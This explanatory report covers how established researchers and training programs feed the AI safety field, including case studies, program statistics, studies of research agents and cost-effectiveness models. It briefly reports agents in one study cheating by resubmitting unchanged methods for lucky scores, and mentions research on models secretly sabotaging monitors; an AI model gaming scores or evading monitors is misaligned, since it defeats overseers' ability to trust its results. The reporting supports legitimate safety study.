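Aaronson, who studies the powers and limits of quantum computers at the University of Texas at Austin, came from outside machine learning. In June 2022 he announced in *OpenAI!* that he would take a year's leave to work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI. He had known about people worried by AI risk since about 2005 but kept his distance because he couldn't yet see what anyone could usefully do about it. He reserved 30 percent of his time for his quantum research center and his students, and planned to return to quantum computing full time afterward.

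By that autumn he had worked out a way to watermark text from a language model. Such a model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, then picks one at random. Aaronson's method replaces the random pick with one that only looks random. As he explained to the podcaster Daniel Filan (2023), a function with a secret key gives each candidate token a number *r* between 0 and 1, which depends on the token and the four before it. If the model has given that token probability *p*, the method picks the token with the highest value of

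*r*^(1/*p*)

Suppose the model gives "hill" a probability of 0.9 and "slope" 0.1, and the function gives them *r* values of 0.5 and 0.6. "Hill" scores about 0.46 and "slope" about 0.006, so the model writes "hill". "Slope" would have needed an *r* above about 0.93 to win. To anyone without the key, each word appears exactly as often as the model's probabilities specify, so the text gets no worse. But the chosen words tend to have high values of *r*. Someone with the key can add up log(1/(1 − *r*)) across a passage and check whether the total is too high for ordinary text. The length of text needed for detection grows with the inverse square of its average unpredictability, so text that is half as unpredictable needs to be about four times as long.

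Aaronson needed little machine learning for his watermarking scheme. It uses functions that only look random, which are a standard tool of theoretical computer science. He had told a reader of his announcement that the job would be "continuous with what I've done for the rest of my career". Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built the prototype. Aaronson had been working on AI safety for five months when he lectured on his projects in November 2022 (Aaronson, 2022).

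The result's effect on safety is less clear. Aaronson reports in *Theory and AI Alignment* that OpenAI never deployed the watermark, partly because it feared customers would leave for a competitor. Google DeepMind uses something very similar but restricts access to the detector. A student can also remove the watermark by asking for an essay in French and translating it. Some of Aaronson's colleagues in alignment told him they cared about stopping a superintelligence, not about catching undergraduates who cheat. He answers that watermarking raises the more general question of whether people can mark an AI system so that they always recognize its output. A funder interested only in catastrophic risks might still give the project little credit.

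Aaronson's leave stretched to two years. By May 2024, the two people who had recruited him, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had resigned, and OpenAI was splitting up their Superalignment team. He wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he would move some of his academic work toward safety without giving up quantum computing. A three-year grant from Coefficient Giving now supports a group at Texas, for which he was recruiting doctoral students and postdocs in late 2025. He and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, have also worked on an open question in interpretability, which is roughly whether there is always a short proof when a neural network has a property that would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random one. They worked out which kinds of random network the question makes sense for, but haven't answered it. Aaronson describes himself as moonlighting in alignment, and says he still has no systematic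 answer to what theorists can contribute.

### Two professors who joined Anthropic

Duvenaud moved more gradually. The University of Toronto, where he is a professor, credits him with helping to shape probabilistic deep learning, which builds neural networks that represent uncertainty. He told Filan (2025) that around 2017 he and a colleague, Roger Grosse, decided to finally try to contribute to AI safety, and both took on PhD students. But Duvenaud's CV lists mostly other subjects for the next five years, such as generative models and faster ways to train networks. In June 2023 he joined Anthropic, where he led a team of five that tested whether a model could secretly sabotage the people relying on it or the systems monitoring it. He left in October 2024, the month the team's main paper came out.

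Duvenaud's first safety paper took between a few weeks and six years, depending on the starting date and what counts as safety. In July 2023, a month after he joined Anthropic, he and two coauthors released a paper on how to verify what data a model was trained on. He must have done much of that work in Toronto. In October, he and coauthors including Bowman released a preprint on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Both papers came about six years after his 2017 decision. But he also coauthored a 2019 paper on explaining the decisions of image classifiers, which would be his first safety paper under a broad definition of interpretability.

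After the sabbatical, Duvenaud returned to Toronto and changed subject again. He told Filan that alignment research at Anthropic had grown a great deal while he was there, and that with tenure and a reputation he wanted to work on things nobody else had a reason to do. He chose to study what happens to people once AI can do their jobs, even if technical alignment goes well. By January 2025 he had coauthored *Gradual disempowerment*, a paper on how humanity could slowly lose its influence without a sudden disaster. MATS's *David Duvenaud* describes his main subject now as how to keep states and institutions aligned with human interests. He also advises safety organizations, though his CV includes a drug design company he cofounded and a "vintage" language model from 1930. A funder who had wanted a technical researcher would have got one for about a year and a half, followed by a prominent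 scholar of AI's effects on society, which could be a better result than the funder planned.

Bowman, of New York University (NYU), started much closer to safety. He has studied neural networks for language since 2012. In *Samuel Bowman*, a Future of Life Institute profile from his time as an assistant professor, he said he cared about the risks because he expected companies to use AI in increasingly high-stakes settings even if nobody had shown it to be robust. He also thought more powerful systems might share building blocks with existing ones, so it was worth looking for dangerous failures in current systems. His group specialized in benchmarks, data collection, human feedback and experiments. The Future of Life Institute also published his offer to co-advise students who wanted to study the same risks by other methods.

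Sam Bowman went on leave from NYU in summer 2022. According to NYU, he has spent most of that leave leading a group at Anthropic that works on aligning and evaluating language models. It is hard to date his first safety work because he was already testing language models before he moved, and much of his new work is the same. That overlap also means he probably lost little by moving. MATS's *Sam Bowman* lists him as a mentor who still leads a research group at Anthropic, now working on AI welfare as well as alignment.

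### A professor who rebuilt his research

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had worked on the principles of intelligence since 1986 and was trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately. In August 2023 he described how he came to doubt that this was a good idea in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of advanced AI. He understood the argument, but he expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries and was content to carry on.

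When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did. GPT-4 was then clearly better at reasoning, an ability he had been trying to give AI systems. The improvement apparently came from more computing power and better training rather than any new principle. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. Over the winter and spring of 2023, he began to question the value of his own research.

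Yoshua Bengio began by speaking out. In spring 2023 he signed an open letter calling for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, and by August he had testified to the US Senate. He then led the *International AI Safety Report*, a summary of the science for governments, whose first full edition came out in January 2025. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that year, he presented a technical proposal that he had also set out in a paper. He wants to build an AI system that explains and predicts but has no goals, and to use it as a check on systems that do. Before an AI agent could act, this "Scientist AI" would estimate the probability that the action would harm people, and the action would be blocked if the risk was too high. Because predicting harm doesn't require goals, the Scientist AI should have no motive to deceive anyone.

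To keep the Scientist AI honest, Bengio would change its training data. An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences such as "I agree with you", whether or not the speaker meant them. The Scientist AI would learn that somebody *said* "I agree with you", which is true even if they were lying, and would look for the most probable explanation of why they said it. Bengio admits it isn't obvious that anyone can build a capable system without goals.

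In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero. LawZero (2025) said it was assembling a team of researchers who would put safety before commercial demands. Fortune (2025) reported that it had raised $30 million, including money from the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* reported that Bengio planned to step down as scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, to concentrate on LawZero. LawZero has since announced a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany.

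A new researcher with the same idea could hardly have raised a thousandth of that. Bengio's career is therefore the best example of what supporters of redirecting hope for: an established scientist who brings money, staff and political attention as well as his own work. It also shows the risk that, if the idea is wrong, a famous scientist can direct far more money and talent into it than a newcomer could.

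### What prompted the moves

New AI systems changed the minds of both Bengio and Aaronson. Aaronson changed his mind before ChatGPT, because of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. Both men had thought advanced AI was too far away for anyone to do useful safety work on it, and that view became harder to defend once they could try the systems. Field-builders can't arrange events like these, but they can have something ready to offer researchers when one happens.

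Aaronson's recruitment shows what a good offer looks like. Several readers of his blog had asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He replied that, more than money, he would need a technical question that somebody could potentially answer and on which he had an unusual angle, because he had "an absolutely terrible track record" with topics he merely felt he should work on. Leike saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious. After long conversations with Leike and others, Aaronson concluded that he was.

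OpenAI's team had been most excited by the possibility that theorems about checking proofs could help people supervise AI. These theorems show how a weak but trustworthy verifier can detect false claims by questioning a powerful but untrustworthy prover. But they apply to precise mathematical statements, and nobody knows how to write "this AI will do what I want" as one. Aaronson still hoped to use the idea more than three years later, though his best-known result came from a different problem. A recruiter may therefore only need a problem interesting enough to get the researcher started, even if it isn't the right one.

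Duvenaud and Grosse made their decision together, which must have been less lonely than making it alone in a department where nobody else worked on safety. Duvenaud had attended safety workshops for years as what he called an "AGI-interested mainstream academic", and he thought the organizers hoped he would join them and lend them legitimacy. Some of Aaronson's critics similarly suspected that OpenAI wanted him only for his name. Aaronson said he couldn't prove otherwise and that people would have to judge him by his work.

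AI companies did much of the recruiting, and three of the four professors worked at one. The companies had models to study and engineers to help. Aaronson, Duvenaud and Bowman also took leave instead of resigning, so each could try safety work without giving up a secure post. A field-builder can copy the leave arrangement fairly easily by paying for it and letting the professor keep some ties to the university.

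Aaronson and Bengio had already moved when they received grants, which helped them hire other people. Coefficient Giving gave Aaronson a grant after his two years at OpenAI, and donors funded LawZero about two years after Bengio says he took up his new scientific direction. But companies and donors were eager to support these four researchers, so they were much less likely than most to need a grant to get started. A less famous professor at a university with no money for sabbaticals might need one.

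Neither Aaronson nor Bengio credits an organized outreach program for his move. Outreach could still be useful, since both had heard the arguments long before they acted on them. Aaronson had known for about 17 years about the appeals of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and insistent writer on AI risk. Bengio had read several books and talked to people about AI risk. These arguments may have helped them see what the new systems might mean, or they might have reached the same conclusion anyway. If the arguments did help, a survey like Arkose's, taken six months after an outreach call, would miss most of the effect.

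People also don't always know why they changed their minds. In his 2023 essay, Bengio writes mostly about how fast AI had advanced, and mentions his young grandchild as a reason he couldn't ignore the danger. In the 2025 talk, he says that love for his children and grandchild made him change course. Both accounts can be true, but someone who heard only the talk might design a very different appeal from someone who read only the essay. Aaronson admits he waited until the subject was respectable. He says he had principled reasons for waiting, but concedes that this explanation may be self-serving.

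### Students before and after

Paul Christiano, one of the people who persuaded Aaronson, had been his student. Christiano took Aaronson's course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as an undergraduate, and his project for it became a joint paper on quantum money. He then began a doctorate in quantum computing, worked part time on AI safety, and left quantum computing to work on safety full time. He helped start the safety group at OpenAI and brought ideas from complexity theory into AI safety. Aaronson says this work helped make him optimistic because it gave him the beginnings of a mathematical theory to build on. New researchers can therefore make established ones easier to recruit by turning a vague worry into problems that specialists recognize.

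The effect on the professors' own students was mixed. Aaronson can now offer doctoral places in alignment, but he advertised them more than three years after he first joined OpenAI. Bowman says he led NYU's Alignment Research Group from 2022 to 2024 while spending most of his time at Anthropic. He continued to advise research at NYU but stopped accepting new students, so his move probably reduced the number of doctoral places in his specialty there. The group still exists, though. NYU (2026) announced in July that the group had joined a Microsoft program for testing AI systems and received a $25,000 gift, and named Bowman and another professor, He He, as its leaders.

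A professor who joins a company can start producing safety work quickly, as Aaronson did, while one who stays at a university may take longer but can train more students. Duvenaud has done each in turn. A funder could encourage other professors to do the same by paying for a period at a company on the understanding that they will return to their university.

### The people nobody hears about

These four careers can't show how often redirecting researchers works. Each professor was prominent enough for others to notice the move and had a reason to explain it. If a professor spent a year on safety, made no progress and went back to computer vision, neither the professor nor any program that had paid for the year would have much reason to publicize it.

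Success stories can greatly overstate how many researchers stay in safety work. Suppose 100 established researchers try it, 20 stay and 80 leave. If those who stay are ten times as likely to have their stories told, about 71 percent of the stories will be about people who stayed, although only 20 percent did, and reading more success stories wouldn't reveal the mistake. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that everyone within each group is equally likely to have their story told.

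Surveys of people who work on AI safety have the same problem. They could estimate what share of the field came from established careers in machine learning by asking respondents what they did before, but they would miss people who had tried safety and left, even if everyone replied. Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey also leaves those people out.

Calculating a real success rate requires first deciding what counts as staying. Aaronson and Duvenaud both left if staying means keeping the same employer, but both stayed if it means continuing to work on the risks of AI. If it means spending most of one's time on technical safety research, Bowman clearly stayed, but Aaronson and Duvenaud probably didn't. A useful record would therefore note each person's employer and topic, and the share of time they spent on that topic.

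Companies and residency programs are in the best position to track what established researchers do after they move, because they know every senior researcher they have brought in from another subject, including those who left quietly. They could record each person's previous work, arrival date and the date they first produced something a safety team used, then check again after one, three and five years. The new residencies could do this from their first intake and include people who turned down a place. To protect privacy, companies and programs could publish only the totals.

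Outsiders could build part of the record from published papers. They could start with everyone who had, say, ten papers at the main machine learning conferences by 2020 and none on safety, find those who published their first safety paper between 2021 and 2023, and count how many published another within three years. Silva's sorting of conference papers by topic suggests that software could do much of this, with people checking for relabeled projects. The method would miss anyone who tried safety and published nothing, and would count some people who contributed a little to a colleague's paper and never meant to move. Interviewing a random sample of those who stopped would help to distinguish these contributors from people who moved and then left, and could show what might have persuaded those people to stay.

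## What training programs produce and why they need senior supervisors

Training programs have tracked their participants much better than anyone has tracked redirected professors. MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program have published some of the most detailed figures. Most of their fellows publish research, and many take jobs in AI safety. But both programs choose a few fellows from many applicants who already want to enter the field, and some of those fellows would have succeeded without the program.

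### Who gets in

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers. An unsigned analysis from MATS (2026) describes how the program chose them. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short and scored the rest. The best 600 or so then applied to particular mentors, who ranked the people they wanted. On the empirical track, for people who run experiments, the score was:

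*Score* = 0.50 × *research skills* + 0.35 × *technical execution* + 0.15 × *soft skills*

According to MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of the same analysis, the program cut an applicant's research skills score by 15 percent if their experience was only adjacent to the mentors' work, and by 40 percent if it was distant. MATS welcomes technical researchers with no machine learning experience, but these weights put anyone who has never done research at a serious disadvantage, so most fellows have probably done some research before they arrive. The figures on what fellows did after the program don't separate those with research experience from beginners.

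Getting into MATS has also become much harder. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* puts the acceptance rate at 33 percent in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, or about 7 percent in 2025 if only completed applications are counted. About a quarter of the 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. People who try again after a rejection would probably look for another way into the field if MATS didn't exist.

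The Anthropic Fellows Program has accepted people from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity as well as computer science. But Anthropic looks for applicants who want to reduce catastrophic risks, are excited to move into full-time safety research and would be interested in working at the company. People who fit that description are already close to a career in AI safety.

### What fellows cost and produce

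When MATS was raising money for its 2026 programs, its representative Ryan Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. The cost has probably risen since. In summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow $15,000 to live on and $12,000 for computing. For winter 2027, it offers technical fellows $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing, or up to $62,000 over twelve weeks before housing, meals and travel. Anthropic fellows cost more. They receive $3,850 a week and $15,000 a month for computing, or about $125,000 over four months (Almeida, 2026, *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute*). These totals exclude the time mentors could have spent on their own research.

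In its first four years MATS took 446 fellows, who coauthored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations. That is about one paper for every three fellows, though fellows often work on a paper together. MATS also tracks what individual fellows publish after the program. In three of the older cohorts, 62 percent of fellows who did only the main program had published at least one paper, compared with 84 percent of those who stayed for the extension. (The tracker appears to list extension fellows under separate cohort numbers, such as 6.1 rather than 6.0.) The extra 6 to 12 months of research may account for the difference, but fellows whose projects are going well also have more reason to apply for an extension, and MATS accepts most who apply.

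More than 200 people have been through the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025, and Anthropic reports that over 65 percent of them have published work from their fellowship. Anthropic originally aimed for every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. Some of those who haven't published may have started or finished too recently. A few projects also had practical uses. One fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), which Anthropic says became a key component of the protections on its more capable models.

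### How many stay, and how many would have come anyway

According to MATS, 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and 10 percent cofounded startups in those areas. Over 35 percent of past Anthropic fellows joined Anthropic to work full time on safety, and the company says many more went to other organizations. The 80 and 35 percent figures aren't comparable, because the MATS figure includes jobs across the whole field, while the Anthropic figure includes only jobs at a single employer that decides whom to hire.

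Three alumni told MATS in its 2024 survey that they were working on AI capabilities rather than safety. Two of them were at Anthropic, helping with pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model.

In a later survey, from 2025, 123 alumni responded, a little over a quarter of the total. MATS treats the results as an upper bound, since successful and engaged alumni are more likely to answer. The most common answer in the results table was better research or technical skill, which 32 people chose, followed by a stronger résumé with 30 and connections with 24. According to the write-up's summary, however, alumni mostly credited the program with giving them connections and a stronger résumé.

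The evidence for other programs is weaker. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a summary of several technical and governance fellowships that also suggests about 80 percent of alumni stay in the field, but it advises caution about the number. It says that short or remote programs probably do worse, and that MATS probably places its fellows more easily than most because of its prestige.

MATS could measure its effect fairly cheaply by tracking the applicants it almost accepted. About 63 were on the waiting list for summer 2026. Suppose 80 percent of the fellows and 60 percent of those on the waiting list were working in AI safety two years later. The program would have raised a fellow's chances of working in the field by about 20 percentage points. At $40,800 a fellow, each additional researcher would have cost about $200,000, four times the figure MATS would get by counting every fellow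 who worked in AI safety.

The comparison would be reasonably fair because selection involves a good deal of luck. In three cohorts, application data explained 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of the fellows. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them, perhaps because nearly everyone admitted had scored well. Some people on the waiting list would join another fellowship, so the comparison would show how much MATS adds over the next best option.

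### The shortage of supervisors

Even a program that turns beginners into capable junior researchers can leave them without anyone to work for. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety for MATS. They described a field with many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality suffers, so organizations often can't grow even when they have money. They hire people who need little supervision and can choose their own research problems, which shuts out juniors who would have become good researchers with a year or two of help.

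Employers rely heavily on references from people they trust, because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision. One interviewee complained that every professor calls their students brilliant. Employers give more weight to a reference from a known safety researcher who has worked with the candidate. They also value fellowships, partly because a mentor can watch someone work for months, but some found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

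MATS calls its report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS chose the organizations itself and has a stake in the conclusion, since it trains junior researchers and is starting a residency for senior people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also concludes that the junior pipeline is strong and senior researchers are scarce. It cites similar findings from BlueDot but draws heavily on Teichman's interviews, so the two reports shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

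Programs seem to be short of supervisors they trust to choose worthwhile projects, and that shortage is harder to fix than a shortage of volunteers. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27 percent of those who applied for winter 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for.

If a shortage of supervisors limits training, redirecting and training depend on each other, because established researchers are one source of supervisors. Kidd's fundraising appeal was for both larger fellowships and the senior residency.

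### How many supervisors it would take

Suppose the field has 50 supervisors and each can take four trainees. If funders pay for 300 trainees, 100 of them will have no supervisor. Adding 25 suitable established researchers as supervisors would provide places for all 300, whereas funding another 100 trainees would leave 200 unsupervised. A funder who had already paid for the trainees should therefore spend any additional money on supervisors.

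An established researcher who is new to safety may not be ready to supervise straight away. A professor of computer vision knows how to plan a project and when to give up on it, but may not know which safety questions matter or which approaches have already failed. If the professor supervises four trainees, all five could waste their time on a poor question.

Suppose each of the 25 newcomers spends a year learning from an existing supervisor, takes up as much of that person's time as a trainee would, and supervises nobody. The 50 supervisors then have room for only 175 trainees, so the number of trainees without supervision rises from 100 to 125. If the newcomers stay and turn out to be good supervisors, they add 100 places in the second year and the shortage disappears.

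Four trainees per supervisor may also be too many. In summer 2026, MATS had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. At that ratio, 50 supervisors could take 60 trainees, and the field would need another 200 supervisors to take all 300 trainees. Mentors have jobs of their own, though, and some could probably take more fellows if they did less research.

At the same ratio of 1.2 fellows per mentor, the 2,000 or so research fellows expected in 2026 would need about 560 mentors, even if every mentor took part in three rounds a year. That may be as many people as did technical AI safety research full time in 2025. The number needed is probably lower, because some fellows work on policy and some programs put several people on one project.

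Programs have cheaper ways to supervise more trainees than finding more professors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a good research manager, who keeps projects on schedule and helps people when they are stuck, doesn't have to be a great researcher. MATS gives every fellow a research manager. A professor who is new to safety could do a similar job from the start, helping trainees design and write up experiments while an experienced safety researcher chose the questions. Each experienced researcher could then supervise more trainees, and the professor would learn the subject while helping them.

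The field can also train its own supervisors. Within about four years of Hobbhahn attending MATS, staff at his organization, Apollo Research, were mentoring MATS fellows. If 5 percent of 200 supervised trainees became supervisors each year, the field would gain 10 a year and fill the shortage of 25 in two and a half years, counting from when the first were ready. An established researcher could be ready sooner with a year of orientation, but not if learning the subject took three years.

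### What research agents can already do

These calculations assume that a junior researcher's work stays as useful as it is now. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, can already write code and run experiments, which is much of what junior researchers do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how far agents could go with a whole research problem. (Chen was in the Anthropic Fellows Program, so a trainee led a study of how much of trainees' work agents could take over.)

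The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix ten kinds of bad behavior in smaller models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and got a score. They could see one another's results. The score for each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the new method closed:

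*Gap closed* = (*new score* − *old score*) / (1 − *old score*)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 closed half of the gap to 1.0. Each problem had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their scores. With two tests, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.3, while the ordinary average would be 0.5. A method that left even one test unimproved got zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing a single test. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

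Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers $150 an hour to spend up to eight hours on an idea for the same tests. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the processors. On three of the problems, no human idea improved every test without harming the model's other abilities.

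But the humans submitted an idea once, for the study's staff to try, and never saw a score, while the agents could learn from each failure. The agents' best result was also the highest of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy measurements is usually partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as a reason to divide the work, not as a direct comparison. In their division, people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They add that researchers at the leading companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time and better incentives.

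The humans were also not especially senior. They had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the problems. Many were probably closer in experience to successful graduates of a training program than to professors. If so, the study is better evidence of how agents compare with recently trained researchers than of how they compare with established ones.

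In a second comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents still relied on human research. All of them read papers by humans first, and in a single test on flattery, they did worse without a literature review. They also tended to follow the approaches favored in the literature, and on flattery 98 percent of their methods were variations on one idea. An agent can't work this way on a failure that nobody has thought of or learned to measure.

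### Where research agents fail

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that had no score to raise. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The first was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The second was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data that differ from the data it learned from. For each question, an agent got six days, $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8 and time on powerful processors to find an answer and write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the results.

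The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. This surprised most of the 11 colleagues who had predicted how this part would go. But the researchers who ran the study rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing hard to follow, although each paper had a few minor findings that interested them.

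The agents' first ideas were similar to the authors', but the agents made poor decisions about what to do with them. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways to detect a change in the data and, when these failed, concluded that no such method would work. The agents asked AI reviewers for comments, and the reviewers raised many of the authors' objections. But the agents gave serious and trivial criticisms similar weight, and usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

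Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

The study by Chen and colleagues used the same Claude model, so the results probably differ because the tasks did. Agents did well when people had already defined success and could measure it, but badly when the agents had to judge for themselves whether a question was worth asking or the evidence was good enough. Much of the important work in safety still requires that kind of judgment, because nobody has a trusted test for whether a very capable system has the right goals.

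### What this means for juniors and seniors

Employers expect the same pattern. The people interviewed for MATS said that experienced engineers get more out of AI tools than juniors, because they notice when the code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later. Most organizations still mainly want "iterators", people who can run experiments quickly on an existing research plan. But within two to five years they expect to need fewer juniors for technical work and more people who can choose a research direction and manage AI systems.

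Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark says in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that the company is hiring more people with a lot of experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work. Yet Anthropic is also taking on more fellows, with mentors in a wider range of subjects. It apparently still values promising beginners, at least when it can watch them for four months before deciding whether to hire them.

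Established researchers already have the kind of judgment that the agents in the Kirgis study lacked, such as knowing when an experiment is too small to rule out an idea. Agents can also do some of the programming and reading that slow researchers down when they change subject. Both points strengthen the case for redirecting established researchers into AI safety. But if a professor picks a bad question, agents can pursue it faster than students can. People with several years of experience in safety research are the best candidates to direct this work, but there are very few of them.

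Junior researchers have traditionally learned judgment by doing the work that agents are taking over. A student runs a hundred experiments, most of which fail, and after a few years can guess which ones aren't worth running. A student who hands the experiments to an agent may never learn this. But agents could also let the same student try as many ideas in a month as they would otherwise try in a year. Whether that teaches judgment faster depends on whether the student has to make the decisions and find out which ones were wrong.

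Programs could build this in by having fellows write down, before an agent runs a set of experiments, which ones will work and why, then compare the predictions with the results. Fellows could also practice reviewing. Kirgis and colleagues have released the expert reviews of their agents' papers and one of the papers, so a fellow could review that paper, pick its most serious flaw, and see whether the expert picked the same one. Neither exercise takes much of a supervisor's time.

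Real projects will still need supervisors, and agents may add to their workload. In the Chen study, agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than a person could check by rerunning them, so each method came with a short paper explaining how it worked. AI monitors also found cheating in 2.4 percent of cases, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a lucky score. If agents doubled the work each trainee brought to a supervisor, and each piece took as long to check as before, a supervisor who could manage four trainees would have time for only two. The 50 supervisors in the earlier example could then take 100 trainees instead of 200.

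## How the comparison depends on the time available

Established researchers can start sooner, and newcomers may cost less. Which group does more in total therefore depends on how long human research will continue to matter and how much a year of research now is worth compared with a year of research later on. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published models that quantified this for several field-building programs.

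### The Center for AI Safety's model

The models measure a program's benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work, starting now, by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning who is at the peak of their career. The topic has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models resist inputs designed to fool them. Any other year of research counts for more or less than this standard. In *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), the formula for one participant covers the 60 years after the program starts:

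*QARYs* = *role* × *ability* × ∫ (*research time* × *relevance* × *productivity* × *discount* × *chance of staying in AI*) *dt*

A program's benefit is its counterfactual effect on this total. In the modelers' simplest example, a program spends $100,000 on 100 average scientists, giving each a 1 percent chance of working for 60 years on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. The benefit is 0.6 QARYs per scientist and 60 in total, or 600 per $1 million.

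The real estimates also weight people by role. A research scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1, so one professor counts as much as 100 students. After graduation, the average student's weight rises to about 0.67 because some graduates become scientists and a few become professors. The professors affect this average most, since even a 5 percent chance of becoming one would add 0.5.

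The modelers use a research discount rate of 20 percent a year, so research that starts next year is worth 80 percent as much as research that starts today. After eight years, roughly the time a student halfway through college needs to finish a doctorate, it is worth 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent. One year of research now is worth about six years of research done eight years from now. At this rate, a whole career that begins in eight years is worth about 0.75 of a research year today, which is less than an equally good researcher would produce in the next twelve months.

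The modelers chose 20 percent mainly because young research fields grow quickly. According to *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, the companion analysis, interpretability might now have 20 percent more researchers if it had started a year earlier. The modelers think 30 percent is also plausible, and that short timelines would be a reason to raise the rate. But they acknowledge that other people expect the best safety work to need more advanced models and better concepts than exist today. Someone who valued research 20 percent more with each year's delay would trade a year of research now for 0.23 of a year in eight years. That person would value a current student's later work about 25 times as highly as the modelers do.

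The models cover three real programs for professionals, a category that includes PhD students as well as professors, scientists and engineers. These were a social event and a workshop at NeurIPS, and the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest to find harmful behavior that someone has hidden in a machine learning model. The student programs were the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day program for high school students; MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates; stipends for undergraduate research; and a university group, which is a composite of real groups and also reaches some PhD students.

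| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social (professionals) | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop (professionals) | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (professionals) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate stipends (students) | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| University group (students) | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| MLSS (students) | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
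| Atlas Fellowship (students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

Every professional program comes out ahead of every student program, and much of the gap is due to time. The last step in the modelers' calculation adjusts for the discount rate, changes in productivity over a career and people leaving AI. It divides the value of the professional programs by about 14 and that of the student programs by 20 to 70. Before that step, undergraduate stipends produced 18,000 QARYs per $1 million and the Trojan Detection Challenge produced 5,500. After it, the Challenge was slightly ahead. The modelers also tried other discount rates, including negative ones for people who prefer later research, and at the lowest rates the stipends did best of all the programs.

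### Small changes in many people

For professionals, the modelers assumed that a contest or a party would lead hardly anyone to change career, but would very slightly change what a large number of people study. For the Trojan Detection Challenge, they assumed that 2 percent of the research by the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered would shift toward trojans, which are hidden behaviors in a model. About half of their research was already on trojans, so its average relevance would rise only from 5.05 to 5.15, on a scale where research on adversarial robustness scores 1.

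A reader who went through the code for the NeurIPS social found that the modelers assumed it would raise the average relevance of attendees' work from 0.206 to 0.257. The reader was surprised that a single social event could raise relevance by 25 percent and lead each attendee to produce an extra half a QARY. The modelers expected about 310 attendees, counting anyone who stayed for more than five minutes.

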